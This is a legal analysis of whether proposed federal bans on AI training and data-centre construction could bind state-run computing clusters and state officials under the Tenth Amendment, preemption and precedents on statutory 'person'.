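# The Tenth Amendment and a federal ban on AI training: state-run computing and state officials

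## What a federal training ban would ask of states, and what the Tenth Amendment says

The Tenth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution concerns the division of power between the federal government and the states. It matters for AI because several bills in Congress would stop the training of the most advanced AI systems, and some states own, or plan to build, computers that could do such training. In training, developers run a system over vast amounts of data, often on thousands of chips, and adjust its internal numbers until it performs well. A training ban is a federal law that forbids or pauses training above some level of computing or capability.

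As of early October 2026, no federal law bans AI training, though members of Congress have proposed bills. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas unveiled one on September 23. It would ban "superintelligence" (AI that exceeds human cognition across many fields, or could destroy humanity) and pause other advanced development until a new federal department writes safety rules, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The bill had no number that day. It is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department* (2026).

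A federal ban on AI training could restrict state-run computing or enlist state officials in enforcement. New York has Empire AI, a computing consortium that includes public universities, and California is planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute. If those machines are large enough, a ban might require their operators to stop certain jobs. Congress might also want states to use their laws, permits, police and inspectors to help enforce the ban, for example by finding forbidden training runs or refusing permits to the data centres that host them.

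This section assumes that Congress may forbid a private company to train such a system, which leaves only the effect on states in doubt. That assumption is fairly safe. *Federalism-Based Limitations on Congressional Power* (2023), a legal overview by the Congressional Research Service, explains that Congress may regulate even local economic activity if, added up across the country, it substantially affects interstate commerce. AI companies buy chips and sell access to their models across state lines. The power has limits, and in *United States v. Lopez* (1995) the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on having a gun within 1,000 feet of a school. But spending heavily to build a product is much closer to commerce than having a gun near a school.

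### The text and what it reserves

The Tenth Amendment reads, "The powers not delegated to the United States by the Constitution ..." The states ratified it with the rest of the Bill of Rights on December 15, 1791, according to the Reagan Library.

The "delegated" powers, which lawyers call enumerated powers, are the ones the Constitution lists for the federal government. Annenberg Classroom's *10th Amendment* gives as examples the powers to declare war, collect taxes and regulate interstate business. Congress must base every law it passes on a listed power. State legislatures don't need one because they have a general authority over health, safety and morals, which lawyers call the police power. A state legislature may, for example, ban fireworks simply because it thinks they are dangerous.

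Supporters of the new Constitution feared that a list of rights would suggest that the federal government held powers beyond those it had received, and the Tenth Amendment was meant to prevent that reading. The House of Representatives voted 32 to 17 against inserting "expressly" before "delegated". When Maryland fought the national bank in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), its lawyer argued that the amendment reserved to the states the power to create corporations. Chief Justice John Marshall answered that nothing in the Constitution excluded implied powers, and pointed to the omission of "expressly". By the same reasoning, a training ban is not unconstitutional merely because the Constitution does not mention computers.

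For a time the Court read the amendment more aggressively. In *Hammer v. Dagenhart* (1918) it struck down a federal law against shipping goods made with child labour across state lines, holding that the law invaded a subject reserved to the states. A unanimous Court overruled that decision in *United States v. Darby* (1941) and called the amendment "but a truism that all is retained which has not been surrendered". Constitution Annotated's *Tenth Amendment* (2022), the official commentary that Congress publishes, traces these swings in detail. Under *Darby*, a state cannot defeat a federal law merely by showing that the law resembles the safety laws that states usually make. The Court had already accepted this in 1919, when it upheld a wartime federal prohibition on distilled spirits. A training ban on public-safety grounds would resemble state safety laws in the same way.

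In *New York v. United States* (1992), a dispute over radioactive waste, the Supreme Court described the questions of what Congress may do and what powers the states have kept as "mirror images". If the Constitution gives a power to Congress, the Tenth Amendment does not reserve that power to the states. So if Congress has the power to ban private AI training, the text of the Tenth Amendment alone does not prevent it from doing so.

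States still have some protection. Since the 1990s the Court has enforced limits on how Congress may use its powers on state governments, even powers it undoubtedly has. Constitution Annotated observes that these decisions rest less on the amendment's wording than on the federal system that the wording confirms. People still call the result "Tenth Amendment" law. A state that relied on the text alone would still lose under *Darby*, but it might well win under the modern cases, depending on exactly what Congress had told it to do.

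### Supremacy, preemption and two sovereigns

When a valid federal law conflicts with a state law, the federal law prevails. The Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution makes federal laws "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds "the Judges in every State" to them. A state judge must therefore apply a valid federal ban even if the state's own statutes conflict with it.

This displacement of state law is called preemption. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026), a law-journal article, describes its usual forms. In express preemption, Congress explicitly overrides state law. In field preemption, Congress regulates a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for state rules. In conflict preemption, a state law clashes with a federal requirement or frustrates its purpose. For example, if a state licensed large training runs and a federal ban then made those runs a crime,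 the licence would be no defence, even if Congress had not mentioned state licences.

A federal training ban would differ from the moratorium that Congress considered in 2025, which would have barred states from enforcing their own AI regulations for ten years. The Senate struck the moratorium from a budget bill on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. It would have restricted state lawmaking without imposing any federal rules on companies. Hung's case against it centres on the lack of federal rules, because he doubts that courts would readily accept preemption with no federal scheme behind it. A training ban would put a federal duty directly on whoever does the training, and it would displace state law only where that law interfered with the duty. Hung's objection is therefore much weaker against such a ban.

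Federal law prevails when it conflicts with state law, but that does not make state governments part of the federal government. Each state has its own elected government with authority over its residents, who are also subject to the federal government. The Supreme Court calls this "dual sovereignty". Under it, Congress governs people and companies directly, through federal law, agents and courts. If Congress wants a state to govern on its behalf, it generally has to persuade the state, most often by offering money with conditions attached.

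### The state as operator and the state as government

A state bus line owns vehicles, employs drivers and sells tickets, much as a private coach company does. If Congress requires every bus on the highway to have a certain kind of brake, the state's buses need that brake too. But a state legislature, unlike a coach company, makes law for other people, and Congress may not order it to pass a statute on brakes.

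A state acts as an operator when it runs a bus line and as a government when its legislature passes laws. The Supreme Court drew a similar contrast in *Reno v. Condon* (2000), when it upheld a federal privacy law covering drivers' records. The Court found that the law regulated states "as the owners of databases" and did not require them to regulate their own citizens. The modern rule comes from *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a sports betting case. As quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it holds that the special protection for states does not apply when Congress "evenhandedly regulates an activity in which both States and private ...".

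A public university that trains a model on its own cluster is like the bus line. Private companies train models too, so a ban on training by anyone would cover the university as one operator among many. A state agency under federal orders to search private data centres for illegal training would be in the legislature's position, because it would be exercising the state's authority over other people. Such an order is usually called commandeering, which means a federal command that a state government make or not make a law, or that its officials carry out a federal programme. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), a case about background checks on gun buyers, the Court held that Congress may not issue such commands.

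The Tenth Amendment limit now depends on whether a federal law governs something the state does or tells the state how to govern others. The activity's public purpose matters little, so a state university's research computing would gain little protection from the argument that running a university is about as governmental as anything a state does. The Court once tried to shield states' "traditional governmental functions" from some federal laws. In *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), it abandoned that approach as unworkable.

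The same state institution can act as both an operator and a government. A state university operates a computing centre, and its campus police enforce the law. A legislature governs when it votes money for a supercomputer, and the technicians operate it when they later start a training run. The wording of a federal ban therefore matters. A law that prohibits the run itself, whoever owns the machine, applies to an operator, while one that prohibits the legislature from paying for the run applies to a government. The second would be far more exposed to a constitutional challenge, even though the machine might sit idle under either.

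### Who counts as "the state"

The word covers more than the governor and the legislature, and how much more depends on which protection is at stake.

The anti-commandeering rule in *Printz* protects a state's own officers and those of its "political subdivisions", such as counties and cities. Congress therefore cannot order a county sheriff or the state police to raid a data centre.

Sovereign immunity, a state's protection from lawsuits to which it has not consented, covers fewer bodies. It extends to bodies tied closely enough to the state to count as an arm of the state. State agencies qualify, but cities and counties do not. Courts have tended to treat school boards like cities. In *Mt. Healthy City Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), the Court found that a board that could levy taxes and issue bonds was "more like a county or city than like an arm of the State" (quoted in Illinois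 Lawyer Now, 2026). Public universities have often had more success claiming immunity, and the governing boards of universities in Alabama, Florida and California were all parties in the immunity cases that the Congressional Research Service cites.

The status of bodies that a state sets up as separate corporations is more doubtful. New Jersey created New Jersey Transit as a corporation to run buses and trains. One of its buses struck Jeffrey Colt in Manhattan in 2017, and another hit a car carrying Cedric Galette in 2018. When the two men sued in New York and Pennsylvania, the corporation claimed New Jersey's immunity, SCOTUSblog recounts. The Supreme Court rejected the claim 9–0 on March 4, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's case page, *Galette v. New Jersey Transit Corporation*. *NJ Transit Can Be Sued in Other States, Supreme Court Says* (Fischer, 2026) reports that the Court said it had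 never treated a corporation liable for its own judgments as an arm of the state, even one under heavy state control.

That decision could matter to any state that houses its AI computing in a separate corporation, but mainly if Congress allowed private people to sue under the ban. Immunity has never protected a state from a suit by the United States, so neither a state agency nor a separate corporation could use it to block a Justice Department suit to stop a forbidden training run. Immunity also doesn't decide who must obey federal law. New Jersey Transit had to follow federal law before the Court ruled, and would still have had to if it had won.

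State employees are individually subject to federal criminal law. Courts have upheld federal statutes that punish theft from organisations receiving federal money and the bribery of state and local officials. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, proposes the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution, for "entities" and up to 20 years in prison for "persons". Dissolving a state university would raise difficulties that dissolving a start-up does not. But a researcher on a state payroll who knowingly started a banned run would be a person in the ordinary sense, and could be prosecuted whatever the courts decided about the university. The campus police would also have to obey the ban, but Congress could not order them to arrest her for breaking it.

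## The bills before Congress and whether their words cover a state

A federal ban would stop a public university's training run only if the law applied to the university, which depends partly on how the law is worded. A statute may prohibit "persons" or "entities" from doing something, or prohibit the act without saying who is covered, and the Supreme Court reads some of these wordings as excluding states. Three bills in Congress word their prohibitions differently. Only the Sanders and Casar bill would ban training. The other two would restrict the construction of AI data centres and the release of AI systems, but Congress could use their wording in a training ban.

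### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Its temporary pause covers "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 or more operations, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The pause would start at once, and after it ended, a company would need a charter from a new federal department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call adds that developers would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

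An operation here is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. Suppose a university has 1,000 chips, each doing 10^15 useful operations a second. Together they do 10^18 a second and would reach 10^25 in about 116 days, but they would need more than three years to reach 10^26, the threshold in the Risk Evaluation Act described below. A cluster of that size would almost never cross that threshold, though it could plausibly cross 10^25.

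The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, Casar's examples include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. If that ban applies to systems of any size, it could affect a university more than the pause would, because a specialised biology model needs far less computing than a leading chatbot.

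The definition of superintelligence seems to have narrowed during September. An early summary by Sanders and Casar covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The September 23 release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only a system that "exceeds" human performance across most domains, or one that could destroy or disempower humanity. Under the newer definition, a system that only matched human performance would be covered only if it could destroy or disempower humanity.

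Both documents use the phrase "no person or entity" to describe who must obey, and neither explains it. The sponsors published the full bill on September 23. If its definitions name states, they settle whether a state must comply. Otherwise a court would have to decide what "person" and "entity" mean.

The reported penalties suggest that the drafters had businesses in mind. According to Tom's Guide, the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and "unaffiliated individuals" who recklessly break the law. The computing director of a public university is not obviously a company decision-maker, and she is not unaffiliated either. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, and the government could seize assets and intellectual property connected with a violation. As of early October 2026, the bill was in committee.

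### The data centre moratorium

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026) would restrict data center construction rather than AI training. Sanders introduced it on March 25, 2026, and the Senate sent it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day. A May copy of congress.wiki's tracker page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), showed no action after that date.

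Under the bill, the construction or upgrading of AI data centres "may not commence or proceed" from the day it becomes law. A site counts as an AI data centre if its owner uses it to develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. A site also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or server racks of 20 kilowatts or more each. The moratorium would last until Congress expressly ended it and passed laws on a long list of subjects, including federal review of AI products before release, job losses and electricity bills. One of those laws would have to guarantee that later data centres receive no government subsidy, which is an odd condition to apply to a cluster that a state pays for itself.

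A state could keep using its existing machines but could not add to them. Since the bill counts server racks as part of a data centre, replacing old chips with new ones might also be a forbidden upgrade. Over a few years, these restrictions could limit a state's training almost as much as a direct cap on computing.

The moratorium's wording, "Construction may not proceed," does not specify whether the landowner, the builder or the agency that ordered the building must stop. It sets no fines or prison terms, but the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, carry out inspections, and make future permits depend on compliance.

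### The Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. It went to the Commerce Committee and was still a proposal in February 2026. The bill would apply to AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

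S. 2938 would allow training. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of these very large systems to take part and to hand over code, training data and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) on request. Under the bill, "no person may deploy" such a system in interstate or foreign commerce without complying. Deployment includes releasing an open-source system, which universities often do. The fine would be at least $1,000,000 for each day of violation, with no maximum. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

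A developer can have duties under the bill without selling anything. The definition covers "a person" who designs, produces or owns such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, including by taking steps to start a training run. A university planning to publish its model might therefore have to join the programme before releasing it.

S. 2938 defines fifteen terms, including "scheming behavior" and "loss-of-control scenario", but not "person". It borrows its definition of "interstate or foreign commerce" from section 921(a) of the federal criminal code, part of the gun laws, but does not adopt the definition of "person" that comes just before it. That definition would have done little to show whether the bill covers a state, since it lists individuals and various kinds of company but not states.

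A draft AI package from Sen. Blackburn's office may use the same wording. It has sections with the same headings as the main parts of S. 2938, including the one on the obligation to participate.

### When "person" leaves out a state

Courts start from the ordinary meaning of "person," which does not include a state. The Dictionary Act, which supplies default meanings for federal statutes, says that "person" includes corporations, companies, associations, firms, partnerships, societies and joint stock companies as well as individuals, but it does not list governments.

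The leading modern case is *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000). Jonathan Stevens, a former lawyer at the agency, accused it of overstating the hours its staff worked on projects funded by federal grants. He sued under the False Claims Act, which punishes "any person" who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money and lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf. The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the agency was not a "person" he could sue. Justice Antonin Scalia relied on a "longstanding interpretive presumption that 'person' does not include the sovereign".

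Under the presumption, the side arguing that a statute covers a state must point to some positive sign in the text that Congress meant it to. Scalia instead found signs that Congress did not mean to cover states. Another part of the same Act defined "person" to include states, but only for the purposes of that part. He also noted that the Act made violators pay triple the government's losses plus penalties, and that courts are reluctant to impose punitive damages on governments.

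Three years later, in *Cook County v. United States ex rel. Chandler*, the Court held unanimously that a county was a "person" under the same Act, because the law has long treated municipal corporations as persons. A city would therefore find it harder than a state agency to argue that the presumption exempts its supercomputer.

Lower courts usually ask whether a body in between, such as a public university or a state-created corporation, is an arm of the state. Using that test, the federal appeals court for Michigan held that Wayne State University was not a "person" under the False Claims Act, while the appeals court for Maryland and Virginia held that a student-loan corporation set up by Pennsylvania was. Because the test comes from the law of sovereign immunity, the Court's ruling against New Jersey Transit could make it easier to apply a ban to an AI consortium that a state set up as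 a separate corporation, even where nobody is claiming immunity.

The Court has also treated states as persons when they went into business. In *Ohio v. Helvering* (1934), Ohio ran its own liquor stores and objected to a federal tax on liquor dealers. The tax statute applied to a "person" and did not mention states. The Court held that it covered Ohio anyway, reasoning that a state gives up part of its special status when it enters the market looking for customers. The case would be a good precedent for federal lawyers if a state university sold access to its model, but much less useful if the university trained a model for its own researchers.

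Another doubt about *Stevens* affects all three bills. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the result but read the decision as leaving open whether "person" includes states when the United States itself sues, as it would in most suits under a training ban. A state would probably still win the argument that it is not a "person", because it would be strange for one word in one sentence to change meaning depending on who sues, but the Court has not ruled on the question.

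### The clear-statement rule

The clear-statement rule is broader, because it does not depend on any one word. In *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), several Missouri judges argued that the state constitution, which required most judges to retire at 70, violated the federal law against age discrimination. That law expressly covers states as employers, so nobody doubted that it applied to Missouri in general. The dispute was over whether judges fell within its exception for officials appointed "on the policymaking level".

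The Court ruled for Missouri, 7–2. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that if Congress means to alter the usual constitutional balance between the states and the federal government, it must make that intention "unmistakably clear in the language of the statute". Congress did not have to use the word "judges", but the Act had to make plain to any reader that it covered them. The exception could be read either way, so the state won. Justice Byron White, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, accepted the outcome but objected to the rule. He thought it revived the kind of special protection for states that the Court had given up in *Garcia*.

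O'Connor stressed that choosing its highest officials is among the most fundamental decisions a sovereign state makes. Buying chips is not obviously comparable. A federal lawyer would argue that the rule should not apply because Congress regulates dangerous products all the time, so a ban on large training runs would not change the usual balance between state and federal power.

That argument is reasonable, but *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004) weakens it. A federal telecommunications law barred states from prohibiting "any entity" from providing telephone service. Missouri had forbidden its own cities to provide it, and the cities argued that "any entity" included them. The Court ruled against them, 8–1. It applied *Gregory* because the cities' reading would have put federal law between a state and its own subdivisions, and it found "any entity" too unclear for that. The Court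 did this even though telephone service is no more central to a state's sovereignty than computing is.

### What the words would do in each bill

S. 2938 is the easiest of the three bills for a state to escape, because it uses "person" without defining it and its fine of at least $1,000,000 a day looks designed to punish. The punitive nature of a penalty was one of Scalia's reasons in *Stevens* for not counting Vermont as a "person". A court would probably hold that a state agency, or a university that counts as an arm of the state, does not have to join the testing programme. Such a university could train a system above 10^26 operations and publish it without federal testing, while a private university next door could not. That result makes little sense as policy, but the Court in *Stevens* accepted a similar gap in the law on fraud.

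The Ban Act's phrase "no person or entity" is harder to interpret. "Entity" is broader than "person", and a state university is an entity in ordinary English. Congress also presumably meant the extra word to add something. But *Nixon* shows that the Court will read "entity" narrowly when state power is involved, and the summary pairs entities with the "corporate death penalty", a punishment made for companies.

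The federal side's best argument is the Ban Act's purpose. Casar said the aim was that "no one, anywhere" should build AI too powerful to control, according to the Orlando Advocate reprint. A ban meant to prevent human extinction that exempted fifty state governments would be close to absurd. But under *Gregory*, the text must be clear, and a sponsor's remarks in a press release are not part of the text. If the enacted law contained only the phrase in the summary, a court could rule either way, and a state would have a reasonable chance of persuading it that the law did not cover the university as an institution.

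Even if a state were not a "person" under the ban, its programmers and managers would still be bound as individuals. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), federal agents had tapped liquor smugglers' telephones despite a statute that "no person" should intercept and divulge such messages. The government argued that the statute did not cover its own agents. The Court disagreed, explaining that the old presumption that general statutory words do not bind the sovereign serves to protect its established rights and to prevent absurd results, such as applying speed limits to a policeman chasing a criminal. Building superintelligence is not an established right of any state. So even if the ban did not cover a state university, there might be nobody on its staff who could lawfully start a training run.

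A private company that managed a state's cluster, or rented time on it to train its own model, would still have to obey the ban. The gap in the ban would be limited to training runs that a state carried out itself.

S. 4214 is the most likely of the three to cover a state because its moratorium applies to a kind of building, without naming who must comply. The moratorium doesn't use the word "person", so the presumption about that word cannot apply. A data centre on a state campus meets the definition as well as one in an industrial park. The definition does require that the same "entity" own or operate the whole site, but that word only helps to determine where one data centre ends and the next begins.

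A state would cite *Gregory* and argue that nothing in the bill plainly forbids a legislature to put up a public building. It would point out that the bill's findings are about technology executives and their companies, and could add that the bill treats governments as outsiders who grant subsidies or sign agreements with data centres. These are fair points, but they require a court to write an exemption for state buildings into a sentence that has none. A court would more probably apply the moratorium to the state. The bill sets no penalty, so it is unclear what would happen next, but the Justice Department would presumably ask a judge to order the work to stop.

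### A definition that would settle it

Congress has explicitly covered states in earlier laws. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it unlawful for "any person" to build or run a nuclear reactor without a federal licence. Its definition of "person" includes public and private institutions and "any State or any political subdivision of, or any political entity within a State". The University of Missouri, a public university, therefore runs its research reactor under a federal licence. Congress later used a nearly identical list in the statute that carries out the chemical weapons treaty.

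Sanders and Casar compare their prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. If they want the ban to cover states as well, they could copy the definition from the same body of law. One sentence would be enough:

> "Person" means any individual, company, institution or other entity, public or private, and includes a State, any political subdivision or public university of a State, and any body that one or more of them create or control.

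The last phrase is meant to cover consortia, whose status as arms of a state could otherwise be disputed. Congress could add the sentence to S. 2938 unchanged. In S. 4214, it would also need to specify who is prohibited from acting, by changing "construction may not proceed" to "no person may proceed with construction".

Defining "person" to include states would make every penalty written for a "person" apply to a state on its face, including punishments that make no sense for one, so a careful drafter would give states a separate remedy, such as a court order to stop. Under that definition, a state university could no longer rely on *Stevens* or *Gregory*, and would have to argue that Congress has no constitutional power to stop a state from training an AI system. Congress could instead exclude states, also in one sentence. Leaving the word undefined would postpone the dispute until a state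 had started a large training run, when the government would have the least time to litigate.

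## State railroads, buses and driver records: when federal commerce law binds a state

Since the 1930s, states have argued before the Supreme Court that a federal law can be valid against private companies without binding a state, in disputes over customs duties, railway cars, timber and overtime pay. The states won the overtime case in 1976, but the Court overruled that decision nine years later.

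### A university's equipment and a state's railroad

The University of Illinois, a public university, imported scientific apparatus for one of its departments in the 1920s. Some earlier tariff laws had exempted educational institutions, but the Tariff Act of 1922 did not, so customs officers charged the university the ordinary duty. The university paid under protest, arguing that it was an instrumentality of Illinois doing the state's work.

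The Supreme Court ruled against the university in *Board of Trustees of University of Illinois v. United States* (1933). Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes treated the customs duty as a regulation of foreign trade, over which Congress's power is "plenary and exclusive". He reasoned that importing goods was not a state function, even if teaching was.

State AI clusters also depend on imports, because factories in Taiwan make most of the leading AI chips. Congress could therefore restrict state-run computing by limiting chip imports, without mentioning training. But states have their weakest claim to independence in foreign trade, since the Constitution forbids them to tax imports without Congress's consent. A ban on training inside one state would instead rest on the power over commerce among the states, which the Court considered in *United States v. California* (1936).

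California owned the State Belt Railroad, which ran along the San Francisco waterfront. It served about 175 industrial plants and linked the port to interstate railways, moving freight cars for a flat fee. The federal Safety Appliance Act required cars to have couplers that locked on impact, so that workers did not have to step between them. California hauled a car with a defective coupler, and the federal government sued the state for the $100 penalty.

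California said that it ran the line without profit, to help the port, and spent the proceeds on harbour improvements. It argued that it was acting as a sovereign and that the Act did not apply. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone, writing for the Court, thought it "unimportant" whether the state was acting in a "sovereign" or a "private" capacity. He agreed that states have a reserved power to run railroads, but wrote that they gave up part of their sovereignty when the Constitution gave Congress power over interstate commerce. A state using its own powers must therefore obey a valid commerce law, and "can no more deny the power" than an individual can.

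California also relied on an older doctrine that shielded the traditional activities of state governments from federal taxes. Stone replied that this doctrine, which also protected federal bodies from state taxes, limited the power to tax, and that Congress's power over commerce had no such limit.

Stone's reading of the statute would help the federal side in a dispute over whether a ban's wording covers states. The Safety Appliance Act applied to "any common carrier" without mentioning states, and Stone decided whether California was one by looking at what its railroad did. He saw no reason to exempt a state from a national safety law that it could obstruct as easily as a private company could. If a training ban applied to "any developer" of a large model, federal lawyers could argue that a state that trains one is a developer, just as a state that runs a railroad is a carrier. Under the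 later decisions in *Gregory* and *Stevens*, Congress would have a harder time relying on unclear wording.

The federal government had sued in an ordinary trial court in California. The Court approved because the witnesses would be local railway workers and shippers, and it gave little weight to the state's loss of dignity. By the same reasoning, the government could go to the nearest federal trial court to sue over a university's training run, since the engineers who ran it could easily testify there.

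### Timber prices and wage controls

During the Second World War, Washington State tried to sell timber for more than federal price controls allowed. The trees stood on land that Congress had granted the state to support its schools, and the state constitution required a sale at public auction to the highest bidder. In 1943 the Soundview Pulp Company bid $86,335.39, about $9,000 above the federal ceiling. The state's highest court allowed the sale, but before the parties completed it, the federal Price Administrator asked a federal court to stop them.

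In *Case v. Bowles* (1946), the Supreme Court held that the federal price law applied to timber sold by Washington State. Congress had defined "person" in the law to include the United States and "any other government, or any of its political subdivisions". Washington argued that the law could not bind a state unless it used the word "state", but the Court found that the definition plainly covered states. It also reasoned that overpriced timber would do the same harm to the economy whoever sold it.

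According to the syllabus of *Case v. Bowles*, the Court held that the state's power over its land was subordinate to Congress's power to fix prices in order to carry on a war. It added that the Tenth Amendment does not limit powers that the Constitution delegates to the federal government. That statement is now too broad, since the Court uses the amendment to forbid commandeering. The result still stands, and the Court reached it even though the state constitution required the state to take the highest bid. Similarly, a state law requiring a public cluster to serve every researcher who applied would not justify a forbidden training run.

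In the 1970s, Ohio gave its employees a 10.6% raise, but the federal Pay Board allowed only 7%. In *Fry v. United States* (1975), the Court upheld the limit, although the wage-control law did not mention states. But the Court wrote in a footnote that Congress may not use its power in a way that impairs the states' "integrity or their ability to function effectively in a federal system". A year later, a majority based a rule on that principle.

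### The rule that lasted nine years

The Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime, originally excluded state and local governments. Congress extended it to public hospitals and schools in 1966, and the Court upheld that change in *Maryland v. Wirtz* (1968). In 1974 Congress extended it to almost all state and local employees, and a group of states and cities sued.

The states won 5–4 in *National League of Cities v. Usery* (1976). Justice William Rehnquist accepted that Congress could set the wages of private workers doing the same jobs. He compared the states' protection to the right to a jury trial, which limits Congress even when it uses a power it clearly has. Under the new rule, Congress could not displace the states' decisions about their own employees in "areas of traditional governmental functions". His examples were fire prevention, police protection,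 sanitation, public health, and parks and recreation.

Rehnquist drew support from a 1946 tax case in which Stone, the author of the California railroad opinion, had written that a general property tax could hardly apply to a state's capitol building, even if every private owner paid it. Rehnquist took this to mean that treating states and private parties equally is not always enough. He called Stone's earlier comparison between a state and an individual "simply wrong", but left the railroad decision in place because he considered running a railroad not to be a traditional state function.

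In dissent, Justice William Brennan accused the majority of writing its own preferences into the Constitution. He wrote that the Court was "not at liberty to erect a mirror of its own conception" of good government, as quoted in Princeton University's *National League of Cities v. Usery*.

A state university could have relied on *Usery* to challenge a federal ban on AI training. The Court overruled *Wirtz*, which had applied federal wage law to public schools, so public education seemed to be protected. But Justice Harry Blackmun, who supplied the fifth vote, wrote separately that he read the decision as a balancing test. He thought Congress could still regulate state facilities in fields such as environmental protection, where the federal interest was greater and state compliance was essential. A ban meant to prevent a catastrophe resembles a pollution law in this respect, because a single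 state that kept training could defeat the ban's purpose for everyone.

### Why the Court gave up on traditional functions

*Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985) tested the rule on a city bus system. The authority was the main provider of public transport in its area and had received substantial federal aid, according to the case's syllabus. In 1979 the Labor Department issued an opinion that the authority had to pay overtime like any other employer. The authority went to court, and Joe Garcia, one of its employees, sued for overtime. The federal trial court held that running a city bus system was a traditional governmental function, so *Usery* protected the authority.

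The Supreme Court reversed, 5–4. Blackmun had changed his mind, and he wrote the opinion overruling *Usery*. His first reason was practical, that lower courts had tried for eight years to sort government functions into traditional and non-traditional ones, and their results were impossible to reconcile. They had protected licensing drivers but not regulating traffic, and running a city airport but not regulating air transport. The Supreme Court hadn't done much better. Louk, a legal scholar, writes that the rule was "surprisingly hard to implement" and that the justices repeatedly avoided applying it.

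Blackmun then argued that no better definition was available. A test based on history would ignore changes in what states do (schooling, for example, was once largely private) and would force judges to decide arbitrarily how many years make a tradition. A test based on which services only a government can provide would also fail, because people disagree about what governments need to do. Under either test, he thought, unelected federal judges would protect the state policies they liked. He rejected the whole approach as "unsound in principle and unworkable in practice".

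State-run computing illustrates the difficulty. States have not traditionally operated AI clusters, because the technology is too new, but they have traditionally supported university research. A judge could describe the same cluster either way, and the Court in *Usery* did not explain which description to use.

### Protection through Congress

In *Garcia*, Blackmun thought the Constitution protected states mainly through the way Americans choose their federal government. Wilson (2022), in *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority*, summarises the argument: each state has equal representation in the Senate, whatever its size, and states have a part in choosing the president and in setting the rules for who may vote.

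As evidence that the political process protects states, Blackmun pointed to federal grants and to the many laws from which Congress had exempted states, including the main federal laws on workplace safety, private pensions and labour unions. In his view, a court should step in only to correct a failure in that process. He found none in the San Antonio case, where the transit authority faced the same wage rules as hundreds of thousands of other employers, public and private.

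Events soon gave his theory some support. States and cities complained about the cost of *Garcia*, and before the end of 1985 Congress amended the wage law to let public employers, but not private ones, give extra time off instead of overtime pay.

Under *Garcia*, a state that wanted its cluster left out of a training ban would have to ask Congress for an exemption. It might get one for academic research. But the federal wage rules in *Garcia* affected every state, while few states have a stake in large AI clusters. If only New York and California had machines big enough for a ban to matter, their four senators would need to win votes from the other ninety-six. They would have some allies, since private universities and technology companies would also want exemptions.

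### What the dissenters said

The four dissenters thought Blackmun had left the states to rely on Congress for protection from Congress. Justice Lewis Powell wrote the main dissent, joined by Chief Justice Warren Burger, Rehnquist and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor. Courts do not let Congress judge the limits of its own power in other areas. They would not uphold a law restricting newspapers, for example, just because newspaper readers elect Congress. Powell saw no reason to treat limits that protect states differently.

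Rehnquist had made a related point in *Usery*. The Court had struck down laws that weakened the presidency even though a president had signed them, and he reasoned that the votes of a state's senators likewise shouldn't cure a violation of the state's rights. He also observed that, since the Seventeenth Amendment, voters rather than state legislatures have chosen senators. A senator from New York therefore answers to voters, who may strongly favor a training ban, rather than to the university that wants to keep its computer running.

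O'Connor stressed how far Congress's commerce power had grown. In a national economy, almost anything a state does affects interstate commerce, so letting Congress regulate any state activity that affects commerce leaves states almost no protection. She wanted judges to weigh the state's autonomy in each case, even if that was difficult. In her view, only Congress's "underdeveloped capacity for self-restraint" now protected what remained of state sovereignty.

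These are serious arguments, and the majority's faith in the Senate looks optimistic in general. But the arguments are less persuasive against a training ban. O'Connor's approach would require a judge to weigh a university's interest in its research against the country's interest in preventing the harms Congress had identified. If Congress had credible evidence that large training runs could kill many people, the university would probably lose. Returning to *Usery* would help a state more against a minor federal rule, such as one setting the pay of the technicians who maintain the cluster.

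### Whether the older rule could return

Rehnquist predicted in a short dissent that the principle of *Usery* would one day regain a majority. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* says that the prediction "was soon to be fulfilled", but this is only partly right. During the 1990s the Court restored protection for states by forbidding commandeering and widening their immunity from private lawsuits. It did not restore the exemption for traditional functions, and states still have to pay the federal minimum wage.

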